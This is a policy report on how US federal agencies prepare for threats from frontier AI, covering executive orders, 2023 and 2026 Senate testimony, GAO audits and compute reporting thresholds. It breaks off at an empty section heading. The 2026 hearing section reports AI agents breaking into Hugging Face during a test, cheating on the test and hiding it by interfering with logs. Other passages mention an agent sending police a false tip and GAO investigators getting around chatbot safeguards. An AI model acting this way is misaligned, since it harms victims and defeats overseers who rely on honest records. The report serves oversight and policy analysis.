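# How the US federal government prepares for advanced technologies and the threats posed by broadly capable AI

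## The threats and the federal bodies that deal with them

Broadly capable AI, also called general-purpose AI, can do many kinds of tasks, including some its developer never planned for. Examples include the chatbots and coding agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI sell. US federal agencies use these systems and also have to work out what harm they could cause, either when someone misuses them or when they run without close supervision. Such harms include breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a pathogen or poison gas, and supplying knowledge about nuclear weapons. Many agencies each do part of this assessment, but none is responsible for all of it.

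Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at a given time. In May 2026 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Anthropic had confirmed talks with US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. By July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Firms now deploy many of these models as agents, which plan and carry out a long series of steps without a person prompting each one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and notes that AI companies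 had disclosed their models' involvement in cyberattacks during the year. Results in chemistry are more mixed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which created the set, tested roughly 30 frontier models on it and found that they were right about half the time, with the best at about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had rated as potentially dual-use. These are the company's own figures, and someone with a correct answer would still have work to do to produce a compound.

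### Why division by subject works badly here

The federal government divides responsibility for dangers by subject, which is sensible for most products. The Associated Press report uses cars as a comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with crash-test dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Its staff know about cars and know in advance what kind of harm to look for.

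A single AI model can explain a step in protein synthesis, write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's network, and discuss uranium enrichment. The specialists best able to judge the biology are in the health agencies, those who can judge the code are at the National Security Agency (NSA) or in Homeland Security, and the nuclear specialists are at the Energy Department. Secrecy makes this division harder to overcome, because testers need to know how a weapon works to tell a correct explanation from a fluent wrong one, and that knowledge is often classified. Testing such a model therefore requires cleared specialists from several agencies to work on it together. The TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security, exists partly for this purpose. The Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models convenes it, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding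 Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains.

Private ownership of frontier models is a separate difficulty. The government built the first nuclear weapons and owned the plants, material and designs. Private firms build frontier models with their own money and staff, and officials generally need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give this access in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. It also notes that voluntary review leaves a gap in the government's coverage if a major developer declines to take part.

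Federal rulemaking is also slow compared with AI development. To issue a binding regulation, an agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final text, and opponents may then sue. Nonbinding guidance can take months too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, allowed 90 days for public comment alone on its nonbinding draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027. Developers release new models every few months and do not plan every ability a model turns out to have, so a rule that lists dangerous abilities can be out of date before it takes effect.

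### What officials can count, guard and measure

Officials who want to know which models deserve attention have to start with something countable. The usual candidate is training operations, the total number of calculations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For the language models in wide use, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per number for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion tokens of text would thus need around 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The attraction for a government is that a developer can estimate this total before training starts,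 when nobody can yet test the model. It is a rough guide all the same. Better training methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations, and a developer can improve a model afterwards by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer on each question.

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Together they make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer deliberately publishes the weights, can do the same, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

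An official cannot tell from either number how dangerous a model is. For misuse by people, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI's help than without it. In the simplest design, researchers give one group the model and a similar group only ordinary resources, then subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. In an invented example, if 25% of novices with the model complete a laboratory procedure and 10% of those without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. If its members have a web search engine or last year's model, the measured uplift will probably shrink even though the new model is just as capable. A question set given only to the model, such as DualChem, can give some indication of uplift, but there is no second group for comparison.

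Uplift also leaves out harm that no user intended. When an agent breaks into a system while doing a permitted task, there is no malicious person whose success rate could be measured.

### The agencies and their powers

The table lists the main federal bodies, their ordinary work, and the legal power each can use against these threats. Most of that work began long before frontier models existed.

| Body | Subject | Legal power |
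|---|---|---|
| Commerce: NIST and its testing center | Measurement and technical standards; tests of frontier models | No power to compel developers; works by agreement |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of sensitive goods, advanced computer chips among them | Can require export licenses and penalize violators |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Foreign electronic communications; defense of the government's most sensitive networks | Can issue binding security orders for those networks; no general power over AI developers |
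| Homeland Security: Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Cyber defense of civilian federal networks; help for hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure | Binding directives to civilian agencies; mainly advice to everyone else |
| Rest of Homeland Security | Borders, domestic threat information, defense against chemical, biological and nuclear attack | Border and criminal enforcement powers, none of them written for AI models |
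| Energy, with its National Nuclear Security Administration | National laboratories and their supercomputers; the nuclear stockpile and the spread of nuclear weapons | Control of secret nuclear weapons data under the Atomic Energy Act |
| Health and Human Services | Disease surveillance, medicines, biomedical research, readiness for outbreaks | Registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins; sets conditions on research grants |
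| Defense | Military operations, networks and weapons research | Control of its own systems; the terms of its contracts |
| Intelligence community (18 organizations, including NSA) | What foreign governments and groups can do and intend to do | Wide powers to collect abroad; tight limits on collecting about Americans |
| White House security, science and cyber staffs | Advice to the president; coordination among agencies | Little of their own; they work through the president's authority |

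Several bodies not listed in the table also have a role. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Office of Management and Budget, in the president's executive office, reviews every agency's spending request. Treasury has long dealt with the security of banks, and since June 2026 it has also been responsible for forming a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with NSA and CISA.

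Nearly every power in the right-hand column applies to a specific thing, such as a chip that crosses a border, a listed pathogen or a government network, and none applies to frontier models as such. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 brief describes compulsory testing before release only as something that proposed legislation would introduce. However, the suspension that the administration required of Anthropic shows that the executive branch can stop a developer if it is determined enough. The brief names no legal basis for that step, and a single intervention against one firm is a poor substitute for a standing power that every developer knows about in advance.

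The NIST testing center comes up most often in this work, though it is among the smallest of the federal bodies involved. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. By May 2026, according to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not seen.

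### Four years of presidential policy

Presidents have set most of the policy in this field by executive order, and orders are easy to undo. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and assigned work to most of the agencies in the table. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed within days. His AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, has three pillars, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),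 was issued on June 2, 2026. Its three pages include a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine models with strong cyber abilities before release. A memorandum on AI in the national security agencies followed three days later. An order renaming the technology came on September 29, followed by the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) covered the task force on October 4.

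Some federal AI policy continued despite the revocation. The Congressional Research Service finds some tasks in the 2026 order similar to tasks in the order Trump revoked. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived the change of president, although the NIST testing center renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. According to the service's brief, federal attention has shifted from AI safety, such as whether a system's behavior fits human values, toward AI security, such as protection against cyberattack. An agent that exceeds its instructions does not fit neatly under AI security, because there may be no outside attacker.

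### From AI to "super intelligence"

The September 29 order also requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the order applies. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's standing with a public worried about jobs and electricity prices. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which has existed since 2017, had its new title by September 30, though it still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* page presents the agency as a major funder of "SI research".

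The order uses "superintelligence" (SI) more broadly than researchers do. Researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people at almost everything. For now, the order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the federal AI program define it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. An official sentence about SI may therefore concern a frontier model or a piece of office software, and only the context will show which.

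The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose a new statutory definition that reflects what current systems can do. Only Congress can enact the definition. Existing statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence", and the order does not change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential documents. Anyone searching federal records on this subject now has to use both names.

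## What witnesses and auditors told Congress was missing

In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the nonprofit research organization RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that no part of the federal government had clear authority over an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed." He thought existing agencies could handle most other uses of AI. The Transportation Department could oversee self-driving cars, for example, and Health and Human Services could oversee AI in medicine. Alstott had recently worked on technology risks at the White House. His testimony is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023).

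The other two witnesses on September 19 had also worked in government. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had been deputy chief scientist at Homeland Security. The hearing lasted less than 90 minutes and also covered drones, deepfakes and quantum computers.

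### Alstott's six recommendations

In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) said that researchers were only starting to learn how to interpret a model's behavior, test it for dangerous abilities and build guardrails. Meanwhile, the computing power, investment and skilled labor behind the models kept growing. Leading companies' models still did unsafe and unexpected things long after release. Once a developer publishes a whole model online, nobody can stop it from spreading.

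If tests are unreliable and a mistaken release is permanent, a single check at the end is a weak safeguard. Alstott therefore wanted oversight of the hardware, the training and the release. Hardware comes first because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in one place and costs millions of dollars, which makes it hard to hide. Tests during training can find a problem while it is still cheap to fix. He recommended that the government:

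1. Require operators to report large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. The operators would also need adequate cybersecurity and would have to know who was running any very large computation on their machines. Banks call such identity checks "know your customer".
2. Require developers of powerful models to guard against theft and leaks during and after training. The threshold could be 10²⁶ training operations, and the duty would extend to people who handle the hardware as well as the code.
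3. Have independent assessors judge whether a frontier model, or its spread, would threaten national security. They would assess the risk before training, test the model at intervals during training and review it before release. Officials could hold back an unsafe model until its developer had dealt with the problem.
4. Create a safe harbor in which companies and agencies could tell each other about safety and security problems and work on solutions.
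5. Require companies that make genetic material to order, or sell the machines that make it, to know their customers.
6. Require screening of synthesized genetic material above a certain length, for example fragments of more than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), for its potential to cause disease.

Alstott offered all three numbers as examples. By the rule of thumb of 6 × N × D, a model with a trillion adjustable numbers would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens of text. In 2023 that was several times more than any developer had used. To see how this relates to the chip threshold, suppose that each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster gets through 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second:

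10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

On that assumption, any cluster that could finish such a run in less than about nine months would have to be reported. The 50-base-pair threshold is low because a buyer can order short fragments and join them.

Alstott compared the assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. When Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI", Alstott answered that the phrase was as vague as "responsible rocket ships". Regulators don't need such a phrase, because they can require that a rocket point away from people's houses. But assessing an AI is harder than the comparison suggests. Engineers can calculate where a rocket is likely to come down, while Alstott had just told the senators that the science of assessing an AI was in its infancy. Testing repeatedly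 during training partly addresses this, because it gives assessors several chances to notice a problem.

His testimony built on earlier appearances by RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence community's advanced research agency. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told the full committee in March 2023 that AI typically moved faster than government could change its policies or reorganize itself. He said the people able to assess it mostly worked for private companies and had rarely worked on national security. He added that AI lacks the signatures intelligence analysts usually look for, so an observer may be unable to tell malicious use from benign use, or an accident from an attack.

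Matheny's eight proposals included short-term and part-time federal appointments for private experts, with security clearances so they could advise on secret matters. He wanted agencies to set safety and security requirements when they buy AI systems. He also asked Congress to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for. Alstott added a specific number to that idea six months later.

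### Where Allen and Murdick differed from him

In his written statement in *Advanced Technology*, Allen recalled that the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month of the battle of Mosul in 2016, about 100 of them to deliver explosives, typically with commercial drones that cost roughly $650. By contrast, the American bioweapons program of the Second World War had needed some 4,000 people. He expected cheaper technology to put more of these capabilities within reach of small groups.

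He noted that existing law already applied to many uses of AI. For example, a bank that uses AI in lending must still obey the rules against discrimination. Since general models do not fit neatly under any one industry's rules, he proposed licenses for the most advanced of them and "know your customer" rules for cloud companies that support their development and use. At the hearing, he added that Congress should consider creating a new agency or a new organization inside an existing one.

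Allen spent at least as much effort on whether officials could do the work they already had. Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips, had told his center that their main databases crashed routinely. Analysts often worked with Google searches and Excel. Allen estimated that fixing these problems would cost $44.6 million a year: $25 million for technology and analysis, $18.4 million for enforcement, including 48 more positions, and $1.2 million for classified office space. He told the senators that the bureau had about 300 people, while one Chinese chipmaker had reportedly assigned 800 to replacing American technology. His own former office at the Pentagon was allowed 100 staff, but the military filled posts with people who might know nothing about AI, and there was no course to train them.

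Murdick (2023) wanted officials to gather information before they built anything large. He asked for both voluntary and compulsory reports of harm from AI, and for stronger outside auditing. He also wanted a review of agencies' existing legal powers to determine which applied to AI, which nobody had done as far as he knew. He said a new agency might be necessary later, but setting one up would take time and money, and Congress should not wait for it. He told the senators that new organizations make mistakes if they get a great deal of money at once, and also fail if they get a little and are then forgotten.

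The most direct disagreement was about biology. Alstott wrote that existing models could already help someone plan a pandemic, while Murdick thought recent coverage might exaggerate that danger because so much of the information was already online. But both wanted mandatory screening of DNA orders, so Congress could require it without settling the dispute.

They also differed over what should come first. Alstott wanted a body that could block a model's release, and suggested it could be an independent agency or part of Homeland Security, the Bureau of Industry and Security or the Energy Department. Murdick preferred small steps, with a review of the results after each. His approach suits frequent, modest harms, because officials can learn from each one, but it would work badly for a single release that nobody can take back. Under Alstott's approach, an agency without reliable tests may block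 a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Senator Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he understood about half of the recommendations and doubted that senators would ever draft a bill on the stages of AI development. He asked a more basic question, who should be in charge of all the threats, and said that as a chief executive he would first give one person that job. The witnesses suggested several agencies but did not settle on one. In his closing remarks, Allen apologized to Romney for the questions the panel had left open.

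Allen had said that agencies needed flexibility and expertise to decide how to share their data, and Murdick wanted policies that officials could adapt as they learned. Lankford replied that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up, and none of the witnesses resolved his objection. He was reluctant to let officials work out the details, but by Romney's account Congress was in no position to write them itself.

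### The hearings of 2026

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee returned to the subject on September 30, 2026, with *Rogue AI* (2026), a hearing before a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The hearing covered an actual attack from that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, during a test of their hacking ability. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter also said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

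Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said policymakers did not know how many such incidents there were because companies might never disclose many of them. Murdick had asked for mandatory incident reports three years earlier. Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Painter also warned that agents are now too fast and too numerous for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

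In 2023 Alstott told Hassan that safety techniques would fail in the long run unless they kept up with the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later testified that safety techniques were falling behind. He wanted stronger monitoring and independent tests throughout development. He also wanted people to remain able to read a model's reasoning, the notes it writes while working toward an answer. When asked how soon systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret, he said "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and they had no reliable way to monitor it.

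Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, described a gap in the law. Many criminal statutes require proof of a person's intent, and there may be none to prove when an autonomous agent acts. He thought existing state and federal law might reach the OpenAI case, but only after a lot of confusing litigation. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hawley took a similar view, saying "if you break it, you pay for it."

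Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempts failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small and midsize American utilities, he said, lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He asked for updated rules on sharing information and a clearer federal point of contact during an attack.

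CISA, Homeland Security's cyber defense agency, is the obvious candidate for that contact, but it has been shrinking. At a confirmation hearing on November 19, senators cited figures showing that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the administration's 2027 budget would cut another $385 million and about 867 positions. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, objected that the cuts would affect programs that warn utilities and states of threats. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, would not say whether he wanted more money or less, but he promised to give the committee an analysis of the gaps.

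Concern about readiness was bipartisan. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (bdnews24, 2026) describes a November 18 letter to the head of the White House task force from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. They asked for faster work on defensive AI tools and for security standards for autonomous agents.

The parties disagree more about what to do. On December 2, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and press for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. House committees have scheduled further sessions on the response to AI incidents, including the Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) and the Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But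 When*, a December 10 hearing on readiness for a major incident.

### What the auditors found

Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, power and food, until January 2024 to assess how AI might affect their sectors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the 17 assessments they submitted. All 17 identified uses of AI in the sector, but none measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both the probability of an event and the size of the harm.

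A hypothetical example shows why agencies need to estimate both the probability of a harm and the damage it would cause. A fault with a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage has an expected cost of $5 million a year. An attack with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million a year, so the rarer event deserves more attention. An agency that only lists possible problems cannot make that comparison or tell which protective measures are worth their cost. GAO found that no agency had fully matched its measures to its risks.

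The agencies had only 90 days for the first round. GAO put much of the blame on Homeland Security, whose instructions did not fully cover the steps of a sound assessment. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully address likelihood. GAO recommended correcting it promptly, and the department agreed.

GAO's latest update, from February 2026, still lists the recommendation as open. Homeland Security told the auditors that it had paused the underlying infrastructure policy during a wider review because of a March 2025 presidential order. It estimated that it would finish the work, essentially a revised form and instructions, by March 31, 2027, more than two years after agreeing to act promptly. Trump had already revoked the order that required the assessments.

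In spring 2026 GAO tested the companies' products itself, an unusual step for an auditor, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had chaired the 2023 hearing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes covert tests in which investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning violent attacks. Safeguards on all four products responded, but the investigators got around every one with common techniques. Each product supplied usable information in less than 12 hours. Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded, in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them."

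GAO judged the plans largely viable after consulting experts, though some contained wrong maps or a wrong date. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) notes that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to write the plans. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance, which GAO accepted, and questioned whether the chatbots had been any better than an ordinary web search. According to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The tests are therefore good evidence that safeguards fail, but only weak evidence that chatbots help attackers more than the tools they already have.

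### Evidence, forecasts and objections

The best-supported claims in the 2023 testimony were the least dramatic. Anyone could confirm that no law required suppliers to screen DNA orders, or check how many people worked at the export control bureau. Allen described staffing at his old office from first-hand knowledge.

Alstott's written claim that existing models could assist with biological attacks was weaker than its unqualified wording suggested. When Hassan asked about the risk, he said that researchers were still working out its size and that RAND's experiment comparing teams with and without AI was unfinished. He also mentioned fairly recent near misses "within the classified record", which the public cannot examine. His warning that a lone actor would eventually be able to start a pandemic was a forecast with no date.

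Some of the more reassuring forecasts now look wrong. Murdick expected the AI systems of the next few years to work in partnership with people, responding to their prompts, but the Hugging Face agents went beyond that. He also thought China's leaders were unlikely to make unpredictable language models a priority. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that by April 2026 two House committee chairmen were worried enough about the spread of Chinese-developed models to open a joint investigation. Murdick had warned, however, that such forecasts were hard, and had asked for a permanent office to monitor new technology.

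Allen told the senators that AI would be 1,000 times better in 20 years if it merely kept pace with Moore's law, the tendency of computers to double in speed every two years. Ten doublings would make computers 1,024 times faster, but nobody has shown that this would make AI 1,000 times more capable.

No witness in 2023 argued against regulation. The panel included nobody from an AI developer, a cloud company or a gene synthesis firm who could have said what the proposals would cost. Alstott said oversight would strengthen American companies by making their products more reliable, but offered no figures. Allen said that reducing risk did not inherently conflict with gaining the benefits. Three years later, no developer testified at the senators' hearing on the OpenAI attack either. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation.

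Senators raised most of the objections. Romney pointed out that a ban on certain American deepfake tools would not bind China, Russia or Iran. Allen conceded this but replied that such a rule could still stop amateurs, who are easier to deter than a foreign intelligence service. In 2026 Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, though she also favored stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate without tight controls, given how tightly it restricts the internet. He may be right, but American developers could still fall behind if US rules were slow or badly designed. The testimony contains no estimate of how far behind they might fall.

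The Republican complaint about unenforced laws is easier to investigate. Doing so would require the inventory of existing powers that Murdick recommended in 2023, then a count of how often agencies have used those powers.

### A checklist of gaps

| Task | Gap | Who raised it | Condition for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is training powerful AI | No duty to report large clusters or identify their users | Alstott, Matheny | Officials learn of a very large training run before it ends, whether or not the developer volunteers |
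| Testing models | Immature science and too few independent tests | Alstott, Hobbhahn | Independent testers examine models during training as well as after it, and compare results with what people can do without the model |
| Deciding on release | Nobody with clear authority to refuse | Alstott, Allen | A named official can delay a dangerous model under a law that applies to every developer |
| Preventing theft | No security duty for those who hold frontier models | Alstott | Developers and data centers must meet a standard, and an outsider checks that they do |
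| Reducing biological risk | Voluntary screening of DNA orders | Murdick, Alstott | Every supplier must screen both the order and the customer |
| Handling incidents | Unreported incidents and no clear federal contact | Murdick, Painter, Gaudette | Companies must report, honest reports have legal protection, and victims know whom to call |
| Assigning leadership | No one in charge of all the threats | Romney, Alstott | One office answers for the whole problem and can settle disputes among agencies |
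| Supplying staff, money and legal powers | Too few experts, weak tools and no inventory of existing powers | Allen, Matheny, Murdick | Agencies have filled the posts, Congress has funded them, and someone has published the inventory |
| Measuring risk, in every task | Lists of dangers without likelihood or size of harm | GAO | Agencies estimate both and choose their protective measures accordingly |

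## Finding out who is training powerful AI

In January 2024, the US government began requiring companies to report their largest AI training runs. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, and as of early December 2026 no other federal requirement has replaced it. Officials now learn about new frontier models mostly from developers who choose to tell them.

The main reason to ask early is to give officials time to prepare. If a company reports a training run before it starts, or during the weeks or months it takes, officials can line up cleared testers and ask how the company will protect the model from thieves. Officials can also compare reports of where the big clusters are with reports of training runs, and ask about any large cluster that has no reported run. Alstott's first recommendation, to report clusters and check who uses them, would have given officials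 most of the information they need for this comparison.

### The duty under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. It covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of adjustable numbers that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Each developer had to report:

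- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from physical and cyber attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to hand over results from their own tests on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

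The order used measures of scale to decide who had to report. The threshold for most models was 10²⁶ training operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but specialized models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold would probably have missed nearly all of them. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Commerce was supposed to update all of these numbers regularly.

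The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It lets the president demand information and reports from "any person", inspect records and premises, and study whether American industry can support the country's defense. Presidents had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau explained its reasoning in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in the Federal Register in September 2024. It said that arms makers already build AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government needed to know which companies were developing the most powerful models, whether those models were reliable and how hard they would be to sabotage. The government also had to prepare for enemies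 who might use such models.

On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford that the survey required companies to report "every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government* reports that she did not say what the government might do with the information. By autumn, companies had reported test results, training plans and large clusters, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The announcement gives no names or numbers, so outsiders can't judge how complete the reports were.

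### The quarterly system that Commerce proposed

The September 2024 proposal would have replaced the one-time survey with a regular schedule. A company would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it planned to cross a threshold within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

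The Federal Register text also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, so an operator could not avoid reporting by spreading them across two buildings. But it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections. The bureau planned to handle biological models in a separate survey.

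A quarterly reporting schedule can let a company finish a training run before it has to notify the government. If a company decided on April 20 to start a month-long run on May 1, the run would finish around the end of May, but the first notice would not be due until July 15, and the detailed answers might not arrive until mid-August. Companies usually plan large runs further ahead than that, so this gap would mostly help a company that wanted to exploit it. Requiring notice before a run starts would close the gap.

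Trump revoked the underlying order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The quarterly rule was still a proposal, and it cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

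By the same arithmetic as for Alstott's proposal, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000. This assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at a common numerical precision, and that training achieves 40% of that peak.

Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a cluster that operators should report. On these assumptions, such a cluster has a peak speed of 10¹⁹ operations a second. The order's threshold was about ten times higher, at 10²⁰ operations a second, or 100,000 chips. A company with 50,000 chips could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days on a cluster that nobody had to report. The developer would still have had to report the training, but officials would have had no list of machines to check that report against.

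Counting clusters is nearly useless for finding out who is training biological models. On the same assumptions, 100 chips can do 10²³ operations in about 29 days. Universities and small companies can get 100 chips, and no workable reporting rule for data centers would set its threshold that low.

Whether a cluster exceeds the threshold also depends on which operations are counted. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The 2024 proposal did not say which to use, so a cluster could exceed the threshold when measured with 8-bit numbers but not with 16-bit numbers.

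### Checking who rents the chips

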